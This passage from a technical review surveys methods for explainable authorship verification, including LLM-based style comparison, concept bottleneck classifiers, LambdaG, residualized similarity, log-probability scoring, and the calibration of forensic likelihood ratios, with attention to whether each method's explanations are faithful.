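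In the main test, the target journalist had written half of the articles. With five samples of the journalist's work, GPT-4.1 had an F1 score of 0.500 when it compared articles without any measurements, and SALA raised the score to 0.619. With 500 samples, the score was 0.681 without measurements and 0.827 with SALA. Zhang and Zhang found that, without measurements, GPT-4.1 consistently judged two articles to differ significantly in style, even when both were formal news reports. GPT-4o made a similar mistake about Leander.

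SALA's vocabulary measures helped more than the model's own style summary. With 500 samples, SALA scored 0.728 using only the vocabulary measures and 0.654 using only the summary. When it had to distinguish three target journalists, those scores fell to 0.524 and 0.188. A summary such as "formal" probably fits most journalists.

SALA still relies on GPT-4.1 to interpret the measurements. The sample prompt gives the measurements for two texts, but not how much they usually vary within one author's work or between authors, and a likelihood ratio requires both. The method also needs a lot of writing by each candidate, since accuracy kept improving up to about 300 articles. Zhang and Zhang tested it only on English news.

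### Letting a classifier set the weights

In a concept bottleneck model, one model scores a text on a list of named concepts, and a second, usually simpler, model predicts the label from those scores. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to hate speech and the replies that oppose it. A language model rates each text on a set of adjectives, and the system predicts the label from these ratings.

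A classifier learns its weights from labelled examples, so a feature that doesn't help to predict the label gets a weight near zero, however impressive it sounds. In the earlier invented example, a difference in rhetorical questions had a likelihood ratio of 0.8. A logistic regression would learn this rule from enough balanced data:

log odds of one author = 0.182 − 0.405 × (1 if the sermons differ, 0 if they match)

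If the sermons differ, the log odds are −0.223 and the probability of one author is 44%, the same as Bayes' rule gave. If several features tend to occur together, the regression divides the weight among them instead of counting each one in full.

The explanation is faithful for the second stage, because anyone can multiply the scores by the weights and get the prediction. The first stage is still opaque. A concept score can also carry information about something other than the named concept, which is called leakage. If a model's ratings of how solemn a sermon is depended partly on the sermon's subject, a classifier that used those ratings would be indirectly using the subject too.

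*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a paper on images, cites evidence that leakage falls substantially when researchers restrict each concept to yes or no and train the two stages separately. But accuracy also falls significantly. A classifier with a fixed list of concepts also can't use anything the list leaves out. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) avoids such lists by having the network learn its own concepts, but someone must work out what those concepts mean.

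Readers can check the scores for some concepts but not others. Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025), in *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, require features to be traceable, meaning that their values rest on reproducible evidence in the text. They exclude "formality" because reasonable readers can disagree about it. By this standard, sentence length and anaphora are traceable, but the tone of a sermon is not. Question marks are easy to count, but deciding which questions are rhetorical takes judgement.

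### Calculating the whole score

If a program finds the features and a formula weighs them, the calculation can be the explanation. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (Nini, Halvani and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LambdaG. The method first removes most of the subject matter by replacing most content words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N".

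The program then builds a simple statistical model of the candidate author's grammar and many similar models from sentences by other people. For each word or punctuation mark in the disputed text, it compares how probable the models make it, given what came before in the sentence:

score = sum over the text of the average of log [P(word, candidate's grammar) ÷ P(word, other people's grammar)]

An exclamation mark therefore counts for the candidate only to the extent that the candidate is more likely than others to use one at that point. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can colour each word by how much it contributed. Nini and colleagues tested LambdaG on 12 English collections and found that it did better overall than seven other methods, including several neural networks.

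These explanations are faithful, but the uncorrected scores greatly overstate the evidence. Barlow and colleagues explain that a score of 4 should mean the evidence is 10,000 times as probable if the candidate wrote the text as if someone else did. Many of LambdaG's scores were between 50 and 100, and one exceeded 3,300. Barlow and colleagues suspect that the formula inflates scores because it treats every repetition as new evidence. In their example, Jamie Starbuck impersonated his wife in writing and used semicolons even more often than she did, and each extra semicolon could have raised the score.

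The usual correction is to calibrate scores on pairs of texts whose authorship is known. Barlow and colleagues instead multiply each score by the share of words in the disputed text that occur only once, which makes repetitive texts count for less. This did better than calibration in about 45% of tests and needs no labelled pairs, though LambdaG still needs known writing by the candidate and comparable texts by other people. Nobody has proved why the new correction works, and Barlow and colleagues have checked it only on English.

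### Correcting a score based on grammar

Zeng and colleagues try to combine countable features with the greater accuracy of a neural network. Their method, residualized similarity, has four steps:

1. A program called Gram2vec measures more than 600 grammatical features in each text, such as function words, punctuation and pairs of adjacent parts of speech. It expresses each one as a distance from the average.
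2. A formula compares the two lists of measurements and gives a similarity between −1 and 1.
3. A neural network predicts the error in that similarity, called the residual. It learns this from pairs with known authors, where the correct score is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors.
4. The program adds the predicted residual to the similarity. If the total is above a chosen threshold, the verdict is "same author".

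In symbols, with *s* for the similarity from grammar and *r* for the predicted residual:

final score = *s* + *r*

Zeng and colleagues then calculate how much of the result to credit to the grammatical features. They call this share the interpretability confidence:

share for a "same author" verdict = (1 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *s* + |*r*|)

share for a "different authors" verdict = (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s* + |*r*|)

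If the similarity is 0.3, the residual is 0.2 and the verdict is "same author", the share is 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 87%. The average share on Reddit comments was 65%.

The table shows how well each approach separated same-author from different-author pairs. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, so guessing gives 0.5. LUAR is a neural network designed to recognise authors, and the combined method here uses it to predict the residual.

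| Texts | Grammatical features alone | LUAR alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Russian comments from Pikabu | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The combined method scores up to four points lower than LUAR alone, but far higher than the grammatical features alone. It also needs a lot of labelled data. Zeng and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 pairs from each collection.

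### What the share doesn't guarantee

A high share doesn't mean the features produced the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, two passages of fan fiction by the same person had a grammatical similarity of 0.20, below the threshold of 0.5, so the features alone would have given the wrong answer. The network added 0.82 and reversed the verdict, but the formula still gives the features a 59% share.

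This happens because the formula measures the features' contribution from the lowest possible similarity, −1, so even a similarity of 0 counts as a contribution of 1 towards "same author". If the network then added 0.6, the verdict would be "same author" and the features would get 63% of the credit.

The share can also be too low. In another example, the similarity was 0.09 and the network added 0.29, which left the total below the threshold, so the verdict was "different authors". The features alone would have supported that verdict more strongly, but the formula ignores the direction of the correction, so the share fell to 76%.

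Another test by Zeng and colleagues suggests that the combined method relies mostly on the network to tell authors apart. They replaced Gram2vec with a different set of features, which included emotion and readability. On Reddit, those features alone scored only 0.59, but the combined method again reached 0.80. The method could therefore give equally accurate verdicts with an explanation based on either set.

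The method also shows only the five features that best fit the verdict. When the verdict is "different authors", it picks the five largest of more than 600 differences, and almost any two short texts will have five large differences. A reader should be able to check them in the text, but the largest difference in the second example is the word "further", which doesn't appear in either passage as printed, perhaps because the paper shows only part of the text.

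Finally, Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *IXAM* that the correction itself has no explanation. It could depend on subject matter or anything else that improves the network's predictions.

### Describing a prediction afterwards

Alshomary and colleagues leave the whole prediction to a neural network and help people investigate it. Their tool, also called IXAM, shows a map where the network has placed authors with similar writing close together. A user can select an area around the disputed text, and GPT-4o describes the style of up to ten authors there. Gram2vec lists their common grammatical features, and the tool highlights examples of both in the texts.

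Highlighting lets a reader confirm that a feature is present, but not that it had the right weight or any effect on the prediction. GPT-4o also chooses which passages to highlight for the features it names, so the check isn't fully independent. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may be unfaithful and suggest checking them with intervention tests.

In one study, three graduate students used IXAM and fixed explanations to judge whether the network's predictions were right. All three found IXAM more helpful, and they agreed more often on which features mattered (38% overlap with IXAM, compared with 3% with fixed explanations). Their accuracy didn't consistently improve. With IXAM they were less confident when the network was wrong, but each student saw only two wrong predictions per system and always used IXAM second, after some practice.

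### Using probabilities and dropping the explanation

Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, don't ask a model for its opinion at all. A language model first rewrites both texts in a neutral style. The researchers then show a model the first text in both versions, as an example of how to turn neutral prose into that author's style, followed by the neutral version of the second text. They measure how probable the model makes the second text's real wording:

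score = log P(second text, given its neutral version and the first text in both versions)

If the same person wrote both texts, using one as an example should make the real wording of the other more probable. The researchers repeat the calculation with the texts swapped and average the two results. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so the best version of the method also compares each score with the same text's scores when the examples come from other texts. These comparisons serve the same purpose as typicality in a likelihood ratio.

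With a Mistral model of 24 billion parameters, this method averaged an F1 of 74.9% on 11 verification tests. A simpler version of the probability method, without the comparison texts, reached 70.3%. Asking a Mistral model of the same size for a reasoned verdict gave 57.3%, and Huang and colleagues' feature-list prompt gave 30.0%. These results fit Hu and Levy's finding that a model's probabilities are often more accurate than its answers to questions. But the best models of 2026 are far stronger than this Mistral model and might do much better when asked directly.

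The method has three main drawbacks. It needs access to word probabilities, which companies often don't provide for their best models. Its best version needs comparison texts from the same source, which Miralles-González and colleagues say isn't feasible in real cases. They also used 2,000 labelled pairs to set the threshold. Finally, the method doesn't explain its scores. A researcher could see which words the example made more probable, but not whether syntax, vocabulary or subject matter was responsible.

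### Using the reasoning to predict errors

A rationale can be useful even if it isn't faithful. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers said in mathematics lessons and give a short reason for each label. The labels included "restating", for repeating a student's words, and "pressing for reasoning", for asking a student to explain. The researchers compared the models' labels with those of human experts.

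They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the words of the reason alone, whether the label was right. It had an F1 score of 0.83 and an accuracy of 81%. Their other figures imply that about 54% of the labels in the test were right, so approving every label would have given an F1 of 0.70. The reasons given for wrong labels tended to be longer and contain more hedging, while those for right labels tended to use more words such as "because".

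Part of this result may come from recognising the label instead of judging the reasoning. A reason that contains "verbatim" probably accompanies the label "restating", which may be easier to get right. When Ahtisham and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each label, F1 was 0.86 for one label but 0.48 for "pressing for reasoning" and 0.46 for another difficult label. Several models labelled the same remarks, so the random split may have put reasons about one remark in both the training and test data.

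Ahtisham and colleagues don't assume that the stated reasons are faithful, and their result doesn't show that they are. A model might choose a label on other grounds, then hedge its stated reason because it finds little support for the label in the text. That reason would be a rationalisation, but its wording would still help predict the error. A faithful account of bad reasoning might also sound confident and escape detection.

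The approach could be tried on the published responses from the Latin sermon study. Hedging might not help much there, because GPT-4o sounded confident when it was wrong about Leander. The main drawback is that the approach needs labelled data from the same task. Ahtisham and colleagues trained their classifier on about 24,000 reasons. Wrong labels from Claude were harder to detect than those from the other models.

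### What a court would need

Forensic practice also leaves the final decision about who wrote a text to the judge or jury. Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, explain that an expert who tells a court who wrote a text goes beyond the expert's role. The expert should instead report a likelihood ratio, an approach supported by the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, among others. An explanation should therefore end with a likelihood ratio rather than a verdict such as "different authors".

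United States federal judges also consider whether a method is reliable. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) lists the factors they weigh under the *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire* rulings, including whether the method can be tested, its error rate and whether experts in the field accept it. Mikros doubts that AI-text detectors meet these requirements, citing one that flagged nearly 98% of a set of English essays by Chinese students. The newest detectors produce far fewer false positives overall, but a court would need the error rate for writers and texts like those in the case.

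Accuracy alone can't show whether a method gives evidence the right weight. Forensic researchers use a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which penalises a method for being confidently wrong:

cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1 ÷ LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

Here LR is the likelihood ratio in favour of one author. A perfect method would score 0, and one that always reported a ratio of 1 would score 1. In the invented example of rhetorical questions, a careful judge reports a ratio of 0.8 when two sermons differ and 1.2 when they match, while a deterministic judge reports 0.001 and 1,000. Both favour the correct answer for 55% of pairs, but the careful judge scores 0.993 and the deterministic judge scores about 4.5, which is far worse than always reporting a ratio of 1.

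Ghatpande and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on short posts by 2,287 Japanese bloggers. They combined five sets of countable features with two embedding-based systems, and the best combination had an error score of 0.325. Combining them strengthened correct evidence and weakened misleading evidence. Systems that produce no explanations can therefore contribute properly weighted evidence if researchers have enough pairs of texts of known authorship to calibrate them. Barlow and colleagues found that with only 40 or 60 such pairs, the standard calibration method sometimes produced error scores above 1.

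The same approach could give a language model's verdict the right weight without relying on its explanation. In the Latin study, GPT-4o with the task-only prompt answered "different authors" for 37% of same-author pairs and about 93% of different-author pairs, so that answer had a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 for same authorship. For Claude, with the expert list and the instruction to ignore topic, the ratio was about 0.78. If the odds were even beforehand, Claude's "different authors" would lower the probability that one author wrote both texts from 50% to about 44%.

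These ratios apply to the verdicts on average, for pairs like those in the study. They can't support the claim that the exclamations in one of Leander's sermons point to a second author. To present that reason in court as the model's own, an expert would need both the likelihood ratio for exclamations and the intervention test proposed earlier.
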